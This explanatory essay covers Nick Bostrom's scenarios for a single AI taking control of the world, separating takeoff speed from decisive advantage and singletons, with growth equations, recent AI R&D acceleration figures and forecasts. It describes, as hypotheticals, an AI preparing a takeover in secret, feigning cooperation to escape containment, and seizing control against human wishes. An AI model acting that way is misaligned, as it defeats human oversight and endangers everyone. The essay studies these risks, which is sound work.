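# Bostrom's scenarios for a single AI taking over the world, and how they differ from a hard takeoff

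## Intelligence, power and world order: the distinctions behind the scenarios

Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University that ran from 2005 to 2024. Since about 2001 he has written about what might happen if people build machines more intelligent than themselves, and in particular how one such machine could take control of the world. In the best-known version, a machine reaches human-level intelligence, improves itself far beyond that level within days, and takes over before anyone can respond. Writers usually call this rapid improvement a "hard takeoff", and many treat it and the loss of human control as one event. Bostrom separates the two, and several of his scenarios do not require such rapid improvement.

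Three of Bostrom's works matter most here. *Existential Risks* (2002) lists ways in which humanity could die out or permanently lose most of its potential, several of which involve a superintelligent machine. *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a short note that a philosophy journal published in 2006, gives the name "singleton" to a world with one supreme decision-maker. The book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the fullest treatment and the source of most of the current vocabulary.

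Those terms cover four separate questions: how fast machine intelligence grows, whether anyone gains enough power to dominate the world, whether whoever has that power uses it, and what political order the world ends up with.

### Superintelligence and takeoff

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess engine does not qualify, because it exceeds people in only one domain. An intellect could qualify by thinking much faster than people do, by combining many smaller intellects, or by thinking better. The definition covers only ability, not what the machine's goals are or whether it controls anything beyond the computer it runs on.

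The takeoff is the rise of machine intelligence from roughly human level to superintelligence. Bostrom draws it as a curve of ability against time. The curve starts at a "human baseline", the effective ability of a representative adult with the information sources and technical aids of a developed country. He fixes this baseline at 2014 so that it does not move as people acquire better tools. A higher "civilization baseline" equals the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. The takeoff is complete when the system is vastly above the civilization baseline, a level he calls strong superintelligence. Along the way, the system may pass the crossover, the point after which its further improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than that of its human engineers.

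A takeoff covers a wide range of capability, from a machine that matches one person to one that outclasses humanity as a whole. A system could therefore be well into its takeoff, and better than any individual human at most things, while the rest of the world combined was still more capable.

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from roughly human-level intelligence to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The fast case is commonly called a "hard takeoff" and the slower ones "soft takeoffs". The classes differ in how much time they leave people to respond. In a slow takeoff, governments could negotiate treaties, universities could train new kinds of expert, and engineers could build, test and replace safeguards. A moderate takeoff would leave time to use existing institutions and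 security systems, but little time to create new ones. In a fast takeoff, the outcome depends almost entirely on preparations people made beforehand, and Bostrom remarks that it could be too late to act before anyone notices anything unusual.

How long a takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it starts. Someone could believe that human-level AI is a century away and still expect it to become superintelligent within hours. Bostrom gives no firm date in the book, but he concludes that a slow takeoff is improbable, using a simple equation that divides the design effort going into a system by the difficulty of improving it.

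### Where "hard takeoff" comes from

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and said it would leave human intelligence far behind. Bostrom thinks Good may have been the first to set out the essentials of this scenario. The paper also discusses the brain at length, including a theory of how it stores meaning and memories, because Good thought nobody could design such a machine without understanding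 more about human brains or human thought.

The word "explosion" suggests speed, but Good's premises don't imply it. Each generation of machines might need ten years to design the next, and the argument would still hold as long as the improvements kept coming. There is also a gap between Good's definition and his conclusion. He compares his machine with any one person, whereas people design computers in large organisations that draw on the work of a whole industry. A machine could outperform every individual designer and still contribute less than the industry does. Bostrom's human baseline and civilization baseline are separated by the same gap.

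Good did not describe a seizure of power either. He wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

The phrase "hard takeoff" is most closely associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI whose 2013 technical report on the economics of self-improvement opens with Good's paragraph and builds on it. In late 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson held a long blog debate about whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, with Hanson as the sceptic. Yudkowsky called such rapid self-improvement a hard takeoff, or "foom", after the noise of something suddenly expanding. He reasoned that when an AI rewrites its own thought processes, each gain feeds into the next, so progress should either fizzle out or accelerate sharply.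 Smooth progress at a pace comfortable for humans would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, and he saw no reason to expect them.

This too is a claim about speed. But Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about how likely an AI was to take over the world, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject. That may be partly why "hard takeoff" has come to suggest conquest. Some writers stretch the term to cover a rise that lasts months, and others apply it to any sudden jump in ability, regardless of how long it takes. Bostrom's "fast takeoff" is more precise because it specifies both what is rising and over what period.

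### Having the power and using it

A decisive strategic advantage is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A government, a company, a small group of people or an AI system could hold one. The advantage is relative to what everyone else has. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might be nowhere near enough today. Intelligence alone therefore does not determine whether an AI has a decisive strategic advantage. A machine that might be unbeatable as the only advanced AI might be beatable in a world full of others.

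An actor with a decisive advantage may not use it. Bostrom's example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. He thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage, or at least have been in a position to get one. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured launching or threatening a first strike. The United States did not conquer the world, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The comparison with AI is loose (Bostrom calls it "vaguely analogous"), and historians could dispute whether a few dozen early bombs would have been enough, but the distinction between having overwhelming power and using it does not depend on the answer.

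A takeover is the act by which a system gains control of the world against human wishes, as distinct from the system's gain in intelligence. Bostrom's takeover story has four phases, and the explosive part of the takeoff fills the second. The system then prepares in secret and finally acts in the open, both of which require a plan and some means of affecting the physical world. Before telling the story, Bostrom also asks readers to suppose that the machine wants to seize power, and he leaves the question of why it would to a later chapter. A rapid gain in intelligence is therefore only part of what a takeover requires, and he has to argue separately for the motive and the means.

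### What a singleton is

Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers would include the ability to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The opposite is a multipolar outcome, in which several powerful agents coexist after superintelligence has arrived.

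Under this definition, the universe could contain many singletons, provided they were too far apart to affect one another. But a government of the whole Earth would not count as a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

Bostrom deliberately defined a singleton broadly. His examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a friendly superintelligent machine so powerful that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. A singleton could also exist without a government. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, those cultures together with their shared values would count as an "agency" in his sense. A self-enforcing moral code might also count. Its followers would give one another preferential treatment, which would give outsiders a reason to join, and eventually everyone would belong. A singleton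 does not have to be uniform or oppressive. It could contain many different independent agents who pursue their own aims, as citizens do in a liberal democracy. A machine singleton could limit itself to guaranteeing security and a few other minimal functions, and its inhabitants might hardly notice it from day to day.

These cases share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race that no participant can safely leave. Bostrom therefore treats singletons as potentially good, bad or neutral. If a state goes wrong, its people can emigrate and its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, but if a singleton goes wrong, so does the whole civilisation. A singleton could also prevent a kind of takeover, in which a state, an elite group or an individual gains a decisive technological lead, for instance through superintelligence, and uses it to harm everyone else.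 Bostrom notes that such a takeover could itself produce a singleton, but that one created in advance might have shared the benefits more fairly.

He also thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. This prediction covers every form on the list, from dictatorship to shared morality, and has no deadline. It is therefore not a forecast of AI rule, though readers sometimes take it as one, and it lends little support to any particular AI takeover scenario.

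### The scenarios of 2002

Bostrom sketched several machine scenarios before he had most of these terms. He defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, and he sorted such risks into four classes. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In "crunches", humanity survives but never develops into anything greater. In "shrieks", an advanced posthuman civilisation arises but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In "whimpers", such a civilisation gradually loses the things people value.

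In one of Bostrom's bangs, people mistakenly program the first superintelligent machine with a bad goal, and it has the power to carry the goal out. In his example, they ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. He ranked the bangs roughly by probability and put this one fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that humans live in a computer simulation that someone switches off. Twelve years later he published a book on the subject.

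The shrieks also include a case in which a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and implements its faulty goals, leading to an impoverished future rather than extinction. In another, a small group of people controls the first superintelligence, selects its goals, and uses it to set up a permanent and intolerant world government. This second case is not clearly an AI takeover, because the machine does what its owners want and everyone else loses control of the world to other people.

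The remaining shriek is takeover by a "transcending upload". An upload is a human mind transferred from a brain to a computer by emulating the brain's computational processes, so that its memories and values survive. Once the mind is software, it is much easier to enhance, because it can run faster, use more hardware, or have its architecture streamlined. Past some point, the enhanced upload may be able to work out how to make itself smarter, and the smarter version may be even better at improving itself. If this runaway process is sudden, one upload could reach superhuman intelligence while everybody else remains at a roughly human level. It could then invent new technologies rapidly and, if it chose, prevent anyone else from uploading. The resulting world might reflect the preferences of that one egoistic upload.

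Suddenness matters in this story because it keeps the others from catching up. If uploading and enhancement spread gradually, many people could go through the process together and no single mind would far surpass the rest. In the story of the mathematical problem, Bostrom does not mention speed. He assumes that the machine's intellectual advantage is large enough to give it the necessary power. So even in 2002, only some of his scenarios depended on a rapid rise.

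### Two cases that pull the concepts apart

Suppose that a company's system climbs from human level to strong superintelligence over a weekend. Its engineers have given it goals that include deferring to them, and it spends the following decades designing medicines and proving theorems on request. This is a hard takeoff. The company may well have a decisive strategic advantage, since Bostrom thinks that whoever controls the first superintelligence probably would. But nobody uses the advantage, and the world's states go on governing themselves, so there is neither a takeover nor a singleton. The speed of the takeoff does not show that this situation would end. Bostrom argues that a superintelligent power with a large enough advantage would probably use it, but his argument rests on premises about the power's motives, its opportunities and the drawbacks of acting, and a fast takeoff does not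 establish any of them.

Suppose that, after a war, the world's states merge by treaty into a federal republic with an elected parliament, one army and the power to tax. No computer is more intelligent than a person. The republic meets both of Bostrom's conditions for a singleton because it can put down any challenge to its supremacy and it controls its territory. It came about without a takeoff, fast or slow, and without a machine seizing power.

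Concepts that can come apart may still be connected in practice. Bostrom thinks that a faster takeoff makes it more likely that one project will finish far ahead of the others, and a project far ahead is better placed to dominate. How much work speed does varies from one route to the next. These are the main routes by which a single system could come to control the world:

- **Hard takeoff, then takeover:** a system far outgrows human intelligence within days, prepares in secret and then strikes.
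- **Containment, then escape:** operators keep a superintelligence from acting on the world except through channels they choose, perhaps for years, until it gets out or they release a system that has only been pretending to cooperate.
- **A slow lead:** one project pulls ahead over months or years until its rivals can no longer catch up.
- **Partial superiority:** a system that surpasses people in only a few fields, such as hacking or persuasion, finds that those are enough.
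- **One out of many:** several powerful AI systems coexist at first, and a single one later comes to dominate, whether by conquest, merger or agreement.

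## How fast intelligence could grow

Bostrom argues for a rapid takeoff in the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*, but he admits that no comparable change has ever happened within a few years, let alone days. The nearest parallels he finds are the agricultural revolution, which took centuries to millennia, and the industrial revolution, which took decades to centuries. He still thinks a slow takeoff is improbable, based on a simple model of how a system improves.

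### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom writes the model as a fraction:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by quality, so that an hour of a gifted engineer's work counts for more than an hour of a mediocre one's. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The system's intelligence (I) grows over time (t) at a rate equal to optimization power (O) divided by recalcitrance (R): dI/dt = O/R.

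On its own, this equation is nearly a definition. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and for any given effort and improvement, one can calculate a recalcitrance that makes the equation true. Bostrom calls it "merely qualitative". Making a prediction with it requires further assumptions about how effort and recalcitrance change as the system becomes more intelligent.

Recalcitrance often rises, because people make the easiest improvements first. It can also fall. In a jigsaw puzzle, the edges are easy and the middle is hard, but the last pieces are easy again because few gaps remain. Bostrom thinks that most ways of raising intelligence without machines are difficult. Better food helps mainly the malnourished, genetic selection has to wait for children to grow up, and all efforts to run organisations better together raise humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of per cent a year. He expects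 software to be much easier to improve once it reaches human level.

Effort to improve an AI system can come from the system itself, from the project that builds it, and from the rest of the world, including chip manufacturers and academic researchers. Bostrom expects this total effort to grow during a takeoff, because a promising machine attracts money and staff and also gets better at engineering.

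### Exponential and faster than exponential

Suppose that all the effort comes from the system, that this effort is proportional to its intelligence, and that recalcitrance stays constant. The growth rate is then proportional to intelligence:

dI/dt = cI

Here c is a constant that combines how much effort the system gets out of its intelligence with how hard it is to improve. If intelligence starts at I₀, the solution is I = I₀eᶜᵗ, so intelligence grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69/c units of time (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2).

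Exponential growth can be slow. Suppose, arbitrarily, that superintelligence is ten doublings above human level, or about a thousandfold. To get there in a day, the system would have to double its intelligence every 2.4 hours. If it doubled once a year, the takeoff would last a decade and count as slow. The feedback loop makes growth exponential, but the speed depends on c, which the derivation does not specify.

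Now suppose that the system also gets easier to improve as it gets smarter, with recalcitrance falling as 1/I. Dividing by 1/I is the same as multiplying by I, so the rule becomes:

dI/dt = cI²

If intelligence I grows at the rate dI/dt = cI², then 1/I falls at the constant rate c. It starts at 1/I₀ and reaches zero at time 1/(cI₀), when I becomes infinite. The solution is I = I₀/(1 − cI₀t). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third three months, and intelligence passes every finite level before the end of the second year.

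No real system can become infinitely intelligent in a finite time. A computer contains a finite amount of matter, uses a finite amount of energy and cannot send signals faster than light, so recalcitrance must eventually rise steeply. The rule would probably fail much earlier, because its doubling time shrinks toward zero and a doubling would eventually have to take less time than a single experiment. The time 1/(cI₀) is best read as a date by which at least one of the assumptions must have failed.

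The same method works for recalcitrance that rises. In each row of this table, the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence:

| Recalcitrance as I rises | Growth rule | Length of each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | dI/dt = cI² | Half the one before |
| Stays constant | dI/dt = cI | Same as the one before |
| Rises as √I | dI/dt = c√I | About 1.4 times the one before |
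| Rises as I | dI/dt = c | Twice the one before |

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, used a version of the bottom row as an objection to Bostrom. If improvements get harder to find as fast as the system gets better at finding them, intelligence grows linearly, not explosively. Bostrom does discuss rising recalcitrance, although Benthall wrote that he never mentions the possibility. Bostrom says a fast takeoff could happen even if recalcitrance rises moderately, provided effort grows quickly enough. That condition is demanding, because if effort only keeps pace with intelligence, even recalcitrance that rises with the square root of intelligence makes every doubling slower than the last.

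Benthall also argues that limits on prediction, an ability any very capable system needs, restrict how far a system can improve by rewriting its own code. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or collecting better data. Accuracy cannot exceed perfect calculation, and hardware limits speed. A system has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions without data, and it has to interact with the outside world to get data. These limits are real, but Benthall does not estimate how far above human performance they lie, and a system that can rent more computers and run experiments is not confined to rewriting its code. Benthall concedes that the argument is not decisive.

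Bostrom's worked example falls between the first two rows. Before the system can help much with its own design, people put in constant effort and its capacity doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of hardware and software combined. That implies recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capacity (1/I). If recalcitrance keeps falling this way once the system's own effort matches everyone else's, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capacity grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, with the curve going to infinity at 18 months.

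Bostrom's illustration of an intelligence explosion is a moderate takeoff by his own classification, but its pace is very uneven. The first doubling takes more than a third of the time, while the rise from a hundredfold to a thousandfold takes about a week. People watching would have months of warning that something was happening, but very little time near the end.

### Crossover

The bend in that example comes at the crossover, where the system starts contributing more to its own improvement than its project and the rest of the world combined. Making the system 10% better adds little to the total effort well before the crossover, when most of the work comes from elsewhere, but adds nearly 10% well after it, when the system does almost all the work itself.

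The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* uses Google to show how far an ordinary technology company is from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster. Its staff use search too, but if they spend only 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. For this feedback to matter, the company's products would have to do most of the work of making its products.

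Many tools help build better tools without causing an intelligence explosion. Hanson gives the example of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed using computers to create a rapidly self-improving set of tools. An AI project differs if its product can do the whole job of an AI researcher, so the argument for an explosion depends on how close the product comes to that. The crossover can also move further away when investors put more money into a promising project. The system improves faster, but its own contribution has to exceed a larger outside effort.

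*Superintelligence 6* breaks the chapter's argument into ten steps and finds that several are assumptions Bostrom never states. One is that progress before the crossover is either already explosive or fast enough that the crossover will come soon. Another is that recalcitrance does not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. According to the guide, the argument fails as stated, though its conclusion might still be true.

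The guide also tests the premise that attention speeds up research. Government funding for renewable energy in rich countries rose steeply around 1980, after the oil crisis, but the guide's graphs of progress show surprisingly little response, and some are almost straight lines. This single example is a reason not to assume that more funding means faster progress, though it may not apply to software, because progress in renewable energy depends on building physical equipment.

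### What might be waiting to be used

Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance could be low just when a machine reaches human level. Two of them involve an "overhang", an existing resource that the new system can suddenly exploit.

A hardware overhang is computing power that is available but not yet used. If someone wrote a human-level program that ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy enough machines to scale it up by a factor of thousands. More machines could run more copies, and faster machines could speed up each copy. In principle, there is a lot of room for extra speed, since neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and a modern processor performs about two billion steps a second. Bostrom acknowledges that a program that already needed a supercomputer would be much harder to scale up.

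A content overhang is knowledge that people have already written down. Bostrom imagines a machine that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at the speed of a computer. It thinks faster than an adult but knows less, so it is roughly human-level overall. Within a few weeks it has read the whole Library of Congress and knows far more than any human being, without any improvement to its design.

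He also considers a case where programmers have everything they need except one insight. Discovering it could take a machine from below human level to far above it. In a variant, an AI has two ways of solving problems, a set of specialised techniques and a general reasoner, and always uses whichever gives the better answer. While the general reasoner is the weaker of the two, improving it doesn't change the system's results. Once it overtakes the specialised techniques, the whole system starts improving at the reasoner's pace.

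A comment on *Superintelligence 6* objects that developers trying to reach human level will use every resource that helps, so cheap hardware and a readable internet should not still be unused when they get there. AI developers have mostly behaved this way. Language models gained much of their ability from training on internet text, long before anyone called them human-level. Developers have also used rapidly increasing amounts of computation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the computation used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. The paper also lists a shortage of data, which is nearly the opposite of a content overhang, among the obstacles to further growth.

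Some hardware overhang remains despite the objection. Companies have bought enormous numbers of processors to train models and serve customers, and they could use many of them to run copies of any model that became good enough to do research. That would quickly add a large workforce, but only once, and the copies would compete for the computers they need to run experiments.

### A fast rise and a sudden jump

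A fast rise passes through every level of ability in a short time, while a sudden jump skips levels and produces a system far better than anything before it. Most of Bostrom's reasons support a fast rise, and only the single missing insight produces a jump. With the content overhang, ability rises over weeks and passes through all the intermediate stages. With the two problem-solving methods, overall ability starts to rise sharply but skips no levels, and anyone who had been measuring the general reasoner separately would have seen this coming.

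Steady progress in machine intelligence may sometimes look like a jump to people who ignored its earlier stages. Yudkowsky, whom Bostrom quotes, suggests that people place a dull person and Einstein at opposite ends of the intelligence scale because they mostly compare people with one another. On a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, the two are almost at the same point. A machine could therefore improve steadily for years while people dismissed it as stupid, then cross the human range within a month or so.

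Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2018 essay that real jumps in technology are rare because a worse version of almost every technology comes first. His best counterexample is the atomic bomb, which he thinks had special causes, including the natural gap in energy between chemical and nuclear reactions. He also points out that a machine-learning system often goes from useless to excellent within days during training. He thinks this is almost no evidence about takeoff speed, because the relevant comparison is between the finished system and earlier ones. A reader's comment under *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, another 2018 essay, quotes several passages from Christiano's essay.

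A fast takeoff could follow gradual progress up to human level. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of personal research notes, describes a world where AI transforms the economy slowly and then, past some threshold, improves extremely fast. The page quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who thinks any fast takeoff would probably begin in a world already far into a slow one. People would then have powerful AI systems of their own when the fast phase began, and Drexler finds it very implausible that advanced AI would arrive without such systems coming first.

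### Do the arguments assume their conclusion?

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that Bostrom's reasoning is circular, because each of his considerations makes a fast takeoff plausible only if some crucial part of the process is already fast. The general reasoning component can improve the whole system within days only if it improves within days itself, and Bostrom gives no reason why it should. Yudkowsky's scale may show that the human range of intelligence is narrow, but crossing a narrow range can still take a long time. A machine might read a library in weeks, but the speed of takeoff depends on how long researchers need to design the next, better machine.

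The charge of circular reasoning is fair against the case of the two problem-solving methods, which explains how slow progress could be hidden but gives no reason to expect fast progress. It is less fair to Yudkowsky's scale. Another reader replied that any sensible measure of distance should bear some relation to the time needed to cover it, so a narrow human range is weak evidence that an AI would cross it quickly. The essay's other objections are about plausibility, and they could be right even if Bostrom's reasoning isn't circular. Its author doubts that developers would leave hardware unused, and thinks that the idea of one decisive insight fits badly with decades of slow but steady progress.

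The essay deals mainly with recalcitrance and says little about effort, the other half of Bostrom's equation, where his case is stronger. He argues that effort will grow as the machine takes over its own development, and that this could produce a fast or moderate takeoff even if recalcitrance does not fall. This argument isn't circular, but it still has the problem of the constant c, since a feedback loop makes growth accelerate without determining whether a doubling takes a second or a year. Bostrom expects short doublings mainly because software runs at electronic speed. The essay replies that much of the work can't be sped up this way. Engineers have to get many subsystems working together by trial and error, and some calculations don't run faster on more processors because each step has to wait for the one before.

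These replies count heavily against a takeoff that lasts hours, but much less against one that lasts a year or two, which leaves time for many rounds of trial and error. Bostrom's critics also usually attack a stronger claim than he makes. He says that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely than a slow one, but that a slow one can't be ruled out because the shape of the recalcitrance curve is poorly known.

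### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

When Bostrom wrote, nobody could measure the quantities in his equation. Researchers now have rough figures for some of them.

According to the 2025 figures in Forethought's paper, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model of given ability about threefold a year. The cost of running such a model falls about tenfold a year, and the stock of computers for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, the last two trends could increase the number of AI workers 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. The paper concludes that once AI research effort rivals human research effort, a century's worth of technological progress could happen in less than a decade.

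These figures mostly measure optimization power. Twenty-five times as many researchers do not make discoveries 25 times as fast, especially if they share the same laboratories. According to the paper, the trends are also likely to slow, with growth in effective training computation (more computers combined with better algorithms) falling from more than tenfold a year to about fivefold over the following decade.

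*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured how well AI systems choose experiments, using eight open-ended problems typical of advanced AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. The paper compared how much experimental computation each model needed to match the best human expert's score on each task. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37.

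The leading models' efficiency doubled about every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. Recent models reach an expert's score with much less computation, but final scores on the same tasks have kept doubling at a steady rate, about every 14.6 months. The efficiency trend alone looks like the start of an explosion, but the rapid doubling has lasted less than a year. The researchers also supplied the problems, so the test doesn't measure how well the models choose what to work on.

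The most direct evidence on feedback comes from inside Anthropic. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how far the company's own models are speeding up its research, and reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the increase. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement) adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns,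 which in Bostrom's terms means no sign yet of steeply rising recalcitrance. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR's figures allow a rough guess at how near the crossover is. If the old pace of progress is 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI supplies 0.8 out of 2, or 40% of current progress. The crossover requires more than half. The same calculation gives 23% if the true speed-up is 1.4 and 52% if it is 2.9, so on this evidence the crossover could still be some way off or could have just happened. The calculation also treats human and AI contributions as additive, although each probably makes the other more productive.

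Anthropic's figures also put AI's share below half and rising quickly. The company reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

### Forecasts

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thought earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and in 2026 it solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours.

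Patel thinks AI research will go the same way because it suits the strengths current systems have shown in mathematics: persistence and skill at connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. Mathematicians often care more about a new concept than about the answer to a particular problem, but AI companies mainly want methods that work, and a machine that tries thousands of small ideas can find those without a new theory. The comparison is weaker when it comes to checking results, because a computer can check a proof in moments, while testing whether a training method works at full scale means paying for a training run.

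In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves rapidly while the supply of computers and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Better AI systems find ways to use the same computers more efficiently, which produces still better systems, and the loop continues through many tenfold improvements before it stops. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to put much confidence in this scenario. Kokotajlo expects AI to automate the whole research process, perhaps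 in 2027, and thinks that present weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data would then disappear fairly quickly. In terms of the equation, they disagree about whether recalcitrance stays low when only software can still be improved. METR's finding of no strong diminishing returns slightly supports Kokotajlo's view, but it comes from a period when the supply of computers was growing rapidly.

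Others think an explosion could come even sooner. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration METR measured kept compounding, though she calls this the naive extrapolation. Christiano argued in 2018 that jumps are rare. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he now sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government arriving within a year if nothing slows development.

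These are forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive, so they do not translate exactly into takeoff lengths. But the processes behind them mostly take months or years. Erdil describes the software-only singularity as fitting something like ten years of progress into six months, which would be a moderate takeoff. A takeoff lasting hours or days, as in Bostrom's fast case, plays little part in this debate.

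### Where the takeoff begins

The record since 2023 looks most like a moderate takeoff. Abilities that Bostrom's critics expected to take decades arrived within a few years, with weaker versions appearing months before stronger ones. But Bostrom measures a takeoff from when a machine reaches the level of a representative adult, and it is unclear whether that has happened.

One could date the start of the takeoff to early 2023. By then, according to Forethought's paper, the best language models could answer questions fluently and with more general knowledge than any living person. On that view, the takeoff has lasted almost four years without reaching strong superintelligence, so it cannot be fast, and it could still turn out to be slow.

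There are also reasons to think it has not begun. Patel (2026) says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models have not automated white-collar work because they still lack basic learning abilities. An adult in a new job improves over the following months, which current systems do poorly. Owen (2026) answers the title question of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* with an early "No", based on a new test by the research organisation Epoch AI. This is consistent with METR's findings, since a tool can double a team's pace without being able to replace the team.

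Research judgement is another weak spot. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The standard is demanding, because a good idea that nobody happened to publish counts against the model. Experts also disagree about what good judgement is. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests the ability to pick the better of two safety research proposals, and the company estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's labels only 77% of the time. Few representative adults could write a research proposal at all, so the *IdeaTaste* result shows that the models trail expert researchers but does not settle whether AI has reached Bostrom's human baseline.

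Bostrom draws intelligence as a single line, which is part of the trouble. A system that solves famous mathematical problems but learns poorly on the job is far above the human baseline in one respect and below it in another, and there is no agreed way to average the two. If the weakest important ability determines a system's level, the takeoff has not started, and the years since 2023 are part of the lead-up to it. A system that then acquired the missing ability would start its takeoff already superhuman at mathematics and programming, so the pace of progress before the takeoff would be a poor guide to the pace afterward.

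## How a lead becomes a decisive advantage

If several projects reached superintelligence at the same time, none could dominate the others. Chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* therefore covers how far the leading project is likely to be ahead of its nearest rival, and whether that lead is enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

Bostrom begins by comparing the length of the takeoff with the length of the lead. If the takeoff lasts days and the runner-up is months behind, the leader will almost certainly finish its takeoff before the runner-up starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none may ever be far enough ahead to dominate. A moderate takeoff could produce either outcome.

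### Leads in past technology races

To estimate how long a lead might be, Bostrom looks at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted for military or symbolic reasons.

| Technology | Who had it first | Months until the other had it |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | 4 |
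| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | 60 |

Bostrom concludes that leads typically last from a few months to a few years. The leads in all six races are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. But three are four months or less, and the other three are three years or more. A one-year takeoff would have produced a single winner in the three races with long leads and overlapping takeoffs in the other three, so the outcome for AI depends heavily on which group it resembles.

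Leads used to last much longer. China kept the secret of silk for over two thousand years, partly by executing people who revealed it. Bostrom thinks mathematical inventions may be a closer parallel to AI, because nobody needs a factory to copy them. Cryptographers working for the British government knew the main ideas of public-key encryption by the early 1970s and kept them secret, but academics found the same ideas independently in 1976 and 1978.

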